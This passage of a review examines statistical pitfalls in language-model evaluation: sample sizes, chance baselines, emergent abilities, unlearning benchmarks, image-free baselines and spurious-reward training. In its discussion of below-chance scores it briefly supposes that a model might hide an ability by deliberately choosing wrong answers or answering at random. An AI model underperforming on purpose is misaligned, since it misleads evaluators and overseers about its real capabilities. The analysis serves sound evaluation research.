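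Comparing two capable models is a similar problem. In Miller's example, which uses a two-sided test and fairly similar models, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The example removes the randomness in the models' answers by using the probabilities they assign to each option. With one written answer per question, and models that differ on 20% of the questions, detecting the same difference would take about 1,740 questions.

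These formulas use the normal approximation, so one should check them by simulation if they give a small number of questions. In the general method Card and colleagues describe, one assumes a true difference, generates thousands of artificial test results, runs the planned significance test on each, and counts how many are significant in the right direction. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports that the textbook formula was miscalibrated at the sample sizes that formula gave for detecting whether a model had trained on a test.

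### What existing tests can detect

Researchers usually take a benchmark's size as given, so the more practical calculation runs the other way. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true margin that the test would detect 80% of the time. The table gives it for several tests that researchers still use, for a one-sided test at 5% against the baseline shown. The sizes of GPQA and MMLU-Pro come from Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*

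| Test | Items | Baseline | Minimum detectable margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 25% | 7.9 points |
| GPQA | 448 | 25% | 5.2 points |
| CyberSOCEval, threat questions | 588 | 5.7% | 2.5 points |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 790 | 50% | 4.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 11% | 0.7 points |

The minimum detectable margin is larger than the lowest significant margin. On GPQA Diamond, the lowest significant margin is 5.8 points above the baseline, but a model whose true margin is 5.8 points would score below that threshold about half the time. Luck is a minor concern on large tests such as MMLU-Pro, where clues in the options are far more likely than luck to explain a score slightly above 11%.

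To save money, evaluators often run only a small part of a large test. Yauney and colleagues studied how often such subsets rank two models in the same order as the full test does. They called a subset reliable if it gave the right order 80% of the time, which is easier to achieve than 80% power because the difference doesn't have to be significant. With ten questions, no selection method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, more than half the comparisons between models of similar size were unreliable. Ranking fairly similar models often took 250 questions, and at that size choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialised methods.

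### Audits of test size

Card and colleagues did the first large audit of this kind in language research, before the current generation of models. They compared the minimum detectable effect of each test in GLUE, a leading set of language tests at the time, with the average improvement that papers reported.

| GLUE test | Items | Minimum detectable improvement | Average reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
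| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |

The first three tests were too small to reliably detect the improvements people were looking for, while the larger ones were mostly adequate. Most of the papers did not report a significance test, so Card and colleagues predicted from other results how often each pair of models would agree. By this estimate, only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. When power is low, the improvements that do reach significance tend to be exaggerated.

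Many papers still don't report uncertainty. Arawjo cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reviews papers from 2024 to 2026 that compare systems using a language model as the judge, and finds that about 46% of the eligible ones report a measure of uncertainty. The two reviews cover different kinds of papers, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that reporting has improved. A model coded the papers in the second review, and its answers matched human checks about 88% of the time. Exceptions include Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), who analyse minimum detectable effects for MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks.

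Low power is an even bigger problem for claims that nothing has changed. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run and then report that it scores as well as before. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that such comparisons are routinely underpowered. On a short test, a compressed model that is clearly worse may show no significant loss.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a tolerable difference, such as two points, and must reject both the hypothesis that the compressed model is at least that much worse and the hypothesis that it is at least that much better. If compression changes the result on 10% of items, with gains and losses equally common, the test needs about 2,100 items for an 80% chance of success. The same reasoning applies to a claim that a model is no better than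 chance. Showing that a guessing model's true accuracy is below 27% on a four-option test takes nearly 3,000 items.

### Comparing two models and bounding one

Safety tests often look for rare behaviour, which makes differences between models hard to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates the power that eight widely used safety suites would have to detect a difference if one model gave a harmful response to 1% of prompts and a safer model to 0.5%. The chance of detecting it ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. For AdvBench, which has 520, it was 22.6%.

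For 80% power, each model would need about 3,700 prompts, which is 6.18 times the sum of the two variances, 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995, divided by 0.005². This calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt could reduce the number to about 1,350 at best, if the safer model never fails on a prompt that the other one handles safely. Only the largest suite has that many prompts.

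Kaur's percentages depend on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, and they don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest mainly measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. If the starting harm rate is 8% instead of 1%, half the suites have enough power.

Showing that one model's harm rate is below some limit often takes far fewer prompts. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no harmful responses to n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this falls below 5% at 299 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful responses to 299 prompts has a harm rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for this, including AdvBench, despite its low power to detect the halving. The 95% upper limit after n prompts with no harmful responses is roughly 3/n, or about 0.6% for AdvBench.

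By the same formula, a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has. At a rate of 0.01%, it would take about 30,000. Severe harms may well be this rare, and if they are, a clean result on a public test is very weak evidence that a model doesn't produce them.

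Kaur also measures the strength of a clean result by how much more likely it is under one harm rate than another. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

These limits assume that the prompts are independent and resemble the ones people will send. Many safety prompts are variations on a few templates, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of prompts. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

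It also matters whether the evaluator counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response could be between 0.2% and 1.2%, even before allowing for luck.

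## Why are small margins over chance overinterpreted?

Readers can take a p-value at face value only if the researcher planned one test, ran it once and would have reported the result either way. In practice, researchers try several prompts, compare many models on many tasks, and mostly publish what worked. These practices make small margins over chance look more convincing than they are. Some researchers make the opposite mistake and treat a score near chance as proof that a model can't do something.

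### The best of many attempts

If a researcher tries t prompts on n questions and reports the best score, the fair comparison is with the best of t guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right. All t guessers get at most k − 1 right with probability F(k − 1)^t, so the best of them gets at least k right with probability 1 − F(k − 1)^t. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number right for the best guesser, and dividing by n gives the maximum random baseline:

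maximum random baseline = (1/n) × Σ [1 − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 1 to n.

With t = 1, this is the ordinary random baseline. The table gives some values for yes-no questions.

| Attempts | Baseline, 1,000 questions | Baseline, 100 questions | Lowest significant score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 59 |
| 10 | 52% | 58% | 64 |
| 200 | 54% | 64% | 68 |

The last column is higher than the baseline because the best of ten guessers beats the average best-of-ten score about half the time. The p-value for the best of t attempts is 1 − F(k − 1)^t, where k is the best score. A score of 59 out of 100 has a p-value of 0.044 for a single attempt, but 0.36 if it is the best of ten.

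In Yauney and Mimno's experiments, four of the 16 tasks account for 44 of the 56 results that beat the ordinary baseline but not the maximum random baseline, and eight tasks had no such results. Using the maximum random baseline therefore matters mostly on tasks that the models can barely do.

Yauney and Mimno also tested whether the maximum random baseline predicts how a prompt will do on new questions. They chose the best of 200 prompts on three quarters of each task's questions and then scored it on the rest, where it beat guessing 73% of the time. Predicting success if the first score was above the baseline, and failure otherwise, was right 82% of the time with the ordinary baseline and 79% with the maximum random baseline. But the ordinary baseline predicted success almost every time. These figures and the AUROCs (0.67 and 0.80) imply that it wrongly predicted success for about two thirds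 of the prompts that went on to fail, compared with about a fifth for the maximum random baseline. The stricter baseline also wrongly predicted failure for about a fifth of the prompts that went on to succeed, so it is the better choice only if avoiding false predictions of success is important.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model often gives the same answers to similar prompts. In that case, 200 prompts are equivalent to fewer than 200 independent guessers, and the baseline is too strict. The baseline can also be too lenient when the answer key is skewed, because one prompt may make the model give the most common answer every time. The majority-class baseline is therefore still needed.

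Selection is a smaller problem when models do well or researchers try few prompts. Yauney and Mimno rechecked two other groups' published results. With the best of ten prompts, 3.3% of the above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another fell below the maximum random baseline. With 320 prompt formats and 1,000 questions per task, the share was 9.8%. Readers can calculate this baseline only if they know the number of attempts. In three of 20 papers sampled from a 2023 conference, researchers disclosed that they had reported the best of several prompts, and they gave the number of attempts in only one of those three.

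In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers who claimed models could learn a task from a handful of examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They gave nine models five examples of each of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, and chose among about a dozen prompts using only those five examples. The chosen prompts scored 5–7 points lower on average than the prompts that did best on the test questions. Some of that gap reflects real differences between prompts, and some is probably luck, because the top score in any group tends to be a lucky one.

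### Why significant results exaggerate

Luck inflates reported margins even when a model has some real ability and the researcher tries only one prompt. Suppose a model's true accuracy on four-option questions is 28%, three points above guessing. On a 100-question test, it needs 33 correct answers for a significant result, which happens about 16% of the time. The average score in those cases is 35%, so the apparent margin is ten points instead of three.

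This is called the winner's curse. A 100-question test can't produce a significant result close to the true margin in this example, because 28 correct answers out of 100 is not significant. If researchers publish only significant results, every published margin from a test this size will be at least eight points. With 1,000 questions, the same model would get a significant result about two thirds of the time, and the average significant margin would be just under four points.

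The exaggeration also makes sound replications look like failures. If someone tests the same model on 100 new questions, it will score 28% on average, and readers may conclude that the model got worse or that the first team made a mistake. A statistically significant margin on a short test is therefore better evidence that the model beats chance than of how much it beats chance by.

### Many tests at once

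A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive up to one time in 20, so a researcher who runs many of them should expect some. If 20 models all guess on 100 four-option questions, the chance that at least one of them gets 33 or more right is about 60%. The same problem arises when one model is tested on many subjects. A model that guesses on all 57 subjects of MMLU will probably score significantly above chance in two or three of them.

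The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each p-value must be at most 0.0025, which raises the cutoff from 33 to 39 out of 100. The correction remains valid when the tests are related, but it misses many real effects when there are hundreds of tests. Researchers who screen that many tasks often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant.

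Subgroups are harder to correct for because readers rarely know how many the researcher looked at. If a model scores at chance overall, the researcher can split the questions by topic, length, language and difficulty until the model scores above chance on one group. Searching this way is fine, but the model needs to be tested on new questions from that group before anyone can claim an ability.

### From "above chance" to "has the ability"

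Even a sound p-value is evidence only against guessing, and it is a poor measure of how large an ability is. On 1,000 four-option questions, 274 right answers are significantly more than guessing would give, but a model that knew about 3% of the answers and guessed the rest would get that score. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a score half a percentage point above the random baseline is enough to be significant. A model can therefore score significantly above chance and still be useless in practice.

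Statistical significance does not show what caused the margin. A model that picks up clues from the options will also beat a random guesser, and more questions will only make that result more significant. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that base models, which have been trained to predict the next word but not to follow instructions, can also produce right answers as by-products of patterns in text. For example, researchers have found inside such models a tendency to complete a sentence with the one name that has not yet been repeated.

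A model with this habit completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which is valid. It also completes "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which doesn't follow. The model would get a perfect score on a test made up only of valid arguments like the first. No significance test can reveal the habit, but adding arguments like the second would.

### Scores at or below chance

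A model can have the ability being tested and still score at chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, but the scoring program can read only 31% of its answers and marks the rest wrong. The model scores about 25%, the same as expected from guessing.

Failures on that scale should be obvious to anyone who reads a few responses, but smaller ones are common. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring methods with human readers for eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. When the models explained their reasoning first, a program that searched for set phrases found no answer in 8.2% of responses. Using a language model trained to extract answers instead raised the average measured accuracy from 57.6% to 60.3%. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, the two methods differed by only 0.3 points. Losing a few points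 could erase a small margin over chance, though it hardly matters when accuracy is around 60%.

A wrong answer from a base model may not be an attempt to answer the question correctly. Chan and colleagues point out that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, and that a base model may continue a question the same way.

Averages can also hide opposite results. If a model gets 90% of one half of a yes-no test right and 10% of the other half, it scores 50% overall, although it isn't guessing on either half. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect as models grow. Scores on questions of different difficulty can follow opposite curves, so the average stays flat.

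A score well below chance is evidence that the model is responding to something in the questions. A guesser would get 35 or fewer out of 100 yes-no questions right only about 0.2% of the time. The model may share a common misconception, or the evaluator may have swapped the labels. The model may also be hiding an ability by choosing wrong answers, which requires recognising the right ones. If it hides the ability by answering at random, its score will look like any other guesser's. The number of answers the program failed to read is the first thing to check, because those failures can push any score below chance.

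### Emergent abilities

The debate about emergent abilities centers partly on how to interpret scores near chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical graph, scores stay at chance as models grow, then rise steeply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on today's models would give no warning.

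Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in performance seen as models get larger come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises, p^5 stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

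| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers seems to rise suddenly. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would most likely get none right, and a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task. But its 0.2% accuracy is more than 200 times what someone would get by guessing five digits at random.

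Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in performance between models depend on how answers are scored. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models of the GPT-3 family. The jumps appeared when they scored whole answers and disappeared when they counted the changes needed to correct each answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model's share of fully correct answers was above chance.

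The paper also examines BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks and the source of many of the claims. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had listed there appeared under two of its 39 metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments, since those two metrics may also be among the most widely used. The paper adds that some jumps may be false positives. Its counts of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million), enough for some to show a jump by luck.

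*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth metrics, the Brier score. For each question, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and an even split between four options gives 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

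A model that puts all its probability on a wrong option scores 2. If a larger model splits its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75, even though it still can't tell which option is right. The paper therefore counts only improvement beyond 0.75 as real, and finds that some jumps remain by that standard.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise notes that crossing the baseline can matter in practice even when performance improves smoothly. The dispute remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergence as performance that stays random up to a certain scale, though it notes the objections.

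Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. The steep curve describes how useful the model is to someone who needs all five digits right, while the number of wrong digits gives an earlier warning that a larger model will soon succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out emergent abilities, but their results mean that a chance-level score on a small test is poor evidence that a model has made no progress.

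### Hazardous knowledge and the 25% line

In some safety research, a score near chance is the goal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. They reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. Their unlearning method, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones. The model's score on MMLU fell by only 1.5 points.

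Besides measuring these scores, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to look for the missing answers. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. Later papers often treat the score alone as the measure of forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) takes lower accuracy to mean more successful forgetting, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes accuracy as reflecting whether the model has "truly forgotten". *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score to 26.47% without changing the model's weights. The weights still hold whatever knowledge they held before, so a score near 25% here can only mean that the model doesn't use it.

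The biology questions also contain strong clues to the answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. They also trained models from scratch on data with most text on the hazardous topics removed.

| Biology questions in WMDP | Score |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 25% |
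| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29% |
| Two models trained on filtered data | 40–41% |
| Always the longest option | 46% |
| Three models, options without the question | 50–55% |
| Same design as the filtered models, unfiltered data | 53% |
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 66% |

A model with no knowledge of these topics should therefore score well above 25% if it makes good use of the answer options. The filtered models were trained on little of the relevant text and still scored about 40%. Zephyr-7B's lower score after unlearning doesn't show that it has less knowledge than the filtered models, since the method may also have disrupted how it responds to questions on these topics.

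O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. On these, the filtered models scored 34–35% and the unfiltered one 43%. The published totals imply that the three models still get between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone, even though removing the 405 questions lowered their scores. Most of the filtered models' margin over 25% could therefore come from clues in the options.

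O'Brien and colleagues got better evidence from a second format, in which the models rated each answer separately without seeing the other options. The filtered models scored at about chance in this format. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that the verdict on an unlearning method can change with the format, depending on whether the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer letters, compares those of the full answers, or lets the model write freely.

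A score well above 25% doesn't necessarily mean that the removal failed, either. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the texts used for unlearning cover the questions. At least one long keyword from the correct answer appeared in those texts for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method could therefore remove everything in the texts and leave the model able to answer many of the questions.

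The most direct check is to give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models then did well, so their low scores without the passage probably reflected missing knowledge. When the researchers added circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, the models did poorly even with the answer in the prompt. A low score from those models could mean either that they lack the knowledge or that they can't use it.

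## Which capability claims changed when the baseline was corrected?

### Choosing the assumption behind an argument

One of the clearest reversals came in 2019, on a test of whether models can follow an argument. Habernal and colleagues introduced the test, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in 2018. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

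Guessing on this task gives 50%, and people with no special training average about 80%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT, a leading language model at the time, on the task 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77% on the 444 test questions, and the median run scored 71%. Compared with the 50% baseline, both scores seem to show that BERT understood the arguments.

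Niven and Kao then looked for clues in the wording of the warrants. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained the word "not", and choosing that warrant was right for 61% of those items. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71%, only six points lower than with the whole argument.

A second version of every item balances the clues by negating the claim and swapping the labels of the warrants. For example, the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google is wrong when the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and correct when the claim is that it is. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer helps. After training on the balanced items, BERT scored 53% in its best run and about 50% in the median run.

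This result reverses the claim that BERT understood these arguments. The original training set had only 1,210 items, so the result doesn't prove that BERT could never have learned to understand them. It also isn't evidence about later models.

### Image questions without the image

For a test of visual understanding, the obvious prompt-only baseline is the same model's score without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six widely used benchmarks. They removed the images without telling the models. The models often described pictures that didn't exist and reasoned from them. On average, they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

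This percentage is one raw accuracy divided by another, so it includes what the models would get by guessing. One of the six benchmarks has yes-no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 75% with the scans and guesses at random without them would keep 67% of its accuracy, even though it learned nothing from the text. The table corrects for guessing on two of the other benchmarks, using the paper's counts of correct answers. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, and the version of MMMU-Pro in this study has four.

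| Test and model | Without images | With images | Accuracy kept | Kept after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
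| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected figures are still high, particularly for MMMU-Pro, which already excludes questions that text-only models could solve. But they don't fully support the paper's claim that, in every case, models scored more without the images than the images added. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without the images, and the images added 39.9 points. The counts may come from a different set of runs than the paper's main results.

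A text-only score is weak evidence of what a model does when it has the image. GPT-5.1 gained 28 points on MMMU-Pro from seeing the images, so it must have used them on at least about 28% of the questions. It may or may not have used them on the 48% it could answer without them. Asadi and colleagues make a similar point, and do not claim that models never use images. In the language inference experiments described earlier, models that could have guessed from half of the input still mostly used the rest. A direct test would change the picture so that a different option becomes correct.

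The wording of the prompt also affects the baseline. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell in most question categories. Test makers often use such a prompt to find questions that can be answered without the image, so they probably miss some of them. Gemini 3 Pro also did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about these datasets in training.

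ReXVQA is a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of its training questions without the images. On held-out questions, this model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is unequal because neither the radiologists nor the frontier models had practised on 100,000 questions in the same style. But the result shows that a model can top this benchmark without seeing an X-ray, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can read one.

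Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three of the tests by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23–26% of the questions, but lucky guesses account for much of that loss. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one is right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would remove about half of such questions even if the text contained no clues.

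Scores on the remaining questions are hard to interpret too. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with options A to E, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter removed every question the model had answered correctly without the image, so its score could fall below chance if it repeats its text-only answer whenever it is unsure. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three tests. The second- and third-place models swapped places on two of them, but the new gaps are 1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514, too small to distinguish from luck.

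Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, applied a less drastic filter to 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks. Five smaller models answered each question eight times without the image. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. The researchers then removed questions whose average accuracy was above 80% for yes-no questions or above 50% for others, 40.7% of the total in all. Because they averaged 40 answers per question, a few lucky guesses were not enough to remove a question.

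They then removed faulty questions and those that nearly all models get right with the image, leaving 7,262. Scores on the smaller set are much lower, but the order of 27 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The models range from very weak to very strong, so a high correlation was likely. Still, the result suggests that text clues inflate most models' scores without determining which models rank higher. The two studies therefore weaken the claim that a score on these benchmarks measures visual understanding, but not the claim that the leading models can use images.

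### Repeated sampling and common answers

If a model can try a problem many times, it will solve more problems at least once. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt coverage. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage keeps rising as the number of attempts, k, grows, and that a simple formula describes the curve fairly well:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b).

Here a and b are numbers fitted to each model and test. With a = −1.4 and b = −0.3, coverage is 25% for one attempt, 50% for ten and 70% for a hundred. Such curves encouraged the view that weak models have a lot of hidden ability that extra attempts can bring out.

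A guesser's coverage also rises with more attempts. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, suspected that part of the improvement comes from tests on which a few answers are correct for many questions. Small whole numbers, for example, are common answers to mathematics problems. Without reading the question, their baseline ranks the answers in the training set from most to least common and gives the first k as its k attempts at every test question.

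On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, this list beat repeated sampling for some models. For the others, repeated sampling beat the list but reached only about the same coverage as a mixed strategy, which takes ten answers from the model and the remaining k − 10 from the list. The invented figures below show how that can happen.

| Attempts | Model's answers | Common answers in order | Ten model answers, then common answers |
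|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 65% | 82% |

With 100 attempts, the model beats the list of common answers by five points. In this example, its first ten attempts are good evidence of ability, but the next 90 raise coverage by only 20 points. Guessing 90 common answers instead would raise it by 32 points if they included the right answer to 64% of the questions the model hasn't yet solved. In practice those questions may have rarer answers, which would make the gain from guessing smaller.

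This weakens the claim for tests with short answers, at least when k is large. It doesn't affect tests where the answer is a program or a formal proof, because no list of common answers would contain a working solution. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, *Large Language Monkeys* reports that one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. A list of common patches would fix practically none of these faults. A computer can also often check which program or proof is correct, whereas someone with 100 answers to a mathematics problem still has to choose one.

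### Reinforcement learning and the untrained model's score

In the first half of 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at mathematics with very little information about the right answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven of them that year. One paper trained models with random rewards, another used a single example, and three rewarded models for being confident in their own answers. They compared the papers' scores for the models before this training with those in the developer's reports and in an independent evaluation. Most of the papers' scores were too low, and in several cases the original model, with suitable settings, did better than the trained one.

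The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in the independent evaluation, according to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper. The table starts from 49.4%, adds the gains that Chandak and colleagues quote, and compares the results with 64.3%.

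| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 78.2% | 13.9 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 points | 75.9% | 11.6 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | 74.0% | 9.7 points |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 points | 73.8% | 9.5 points |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 points | 70.8% | 6.5 points |
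| Answers in the right format | 16.4 points | 65.8% | 1.5 points |

By this calculation, more than two thirds of the gain from random rewards disappears. The remaining 6.5 points are about two standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The calculation is rough because it takes the untrained score from one evaluation and the trained scores from another. If better settings would also have raised the trained models' scores, the true gains are larger than those in the last column. Settling this requires running both models under the same good settings, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and individual responses.

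*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper from the *Spurious Rewards* team, gives evidence for the criticism. It describes an irrelevant prompt that raises the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the reported gain from random rewards. The version of *Spurious Rewards* at ICML 2026 still reports gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct ones.

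The 7.7-point difference between those two gains is more informative than either gain alone. It compares two trained models, so an error in the untrained model's score doesn't affect it. It also measures how much the correct answers contributed, which is what most people want to know about a reward.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same set-up and got the same result. Random rewards raised the Qwen model's score, while Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse. But the Qwen model already scored higher before training when the evaluation left out the template, the fixed text it puts around each problem. Training mostly raised the model's score to what it already was without the template. The paper concludes that the gains come largely from getting used to the template and remembering the test.

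There is good evidence for the second part. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Checking the Checkers* describes two other explanations. *Spurious Rewards* argues that random rewards strengthen what a model already tends to do. The training algorithm limits how much each update can change a word's probability, which favours words that were already likely. Qwen often writes out code to solve problems, and this helps it, so doing it more often raises its score even when the rewards carry no information. Another group objects that this effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review calls the question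 open. None of these explanations requires the model to have learned new mathematics from random rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fares better, largely because it reports several baselines of its own. Training on a single example raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6%. Before training, the model put its final answer in a box, as the prompt required, in only about 60% of its responses. The researchers therefore also trained the model with a reward for any answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong. In another test, they put the worked example in the untrained model's prompt. The table gives the results for one of their examples, a short algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail.

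| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Untrained, with the developer's four standard examples | 49.8% | 59.2% |
| Untrained, with the sail problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| Trained on the sail problem, any readable answer rewarded | 65.4% | not given |
| Trained on the sail problem, correct answers rewarded | 72.8% | 79.2% |

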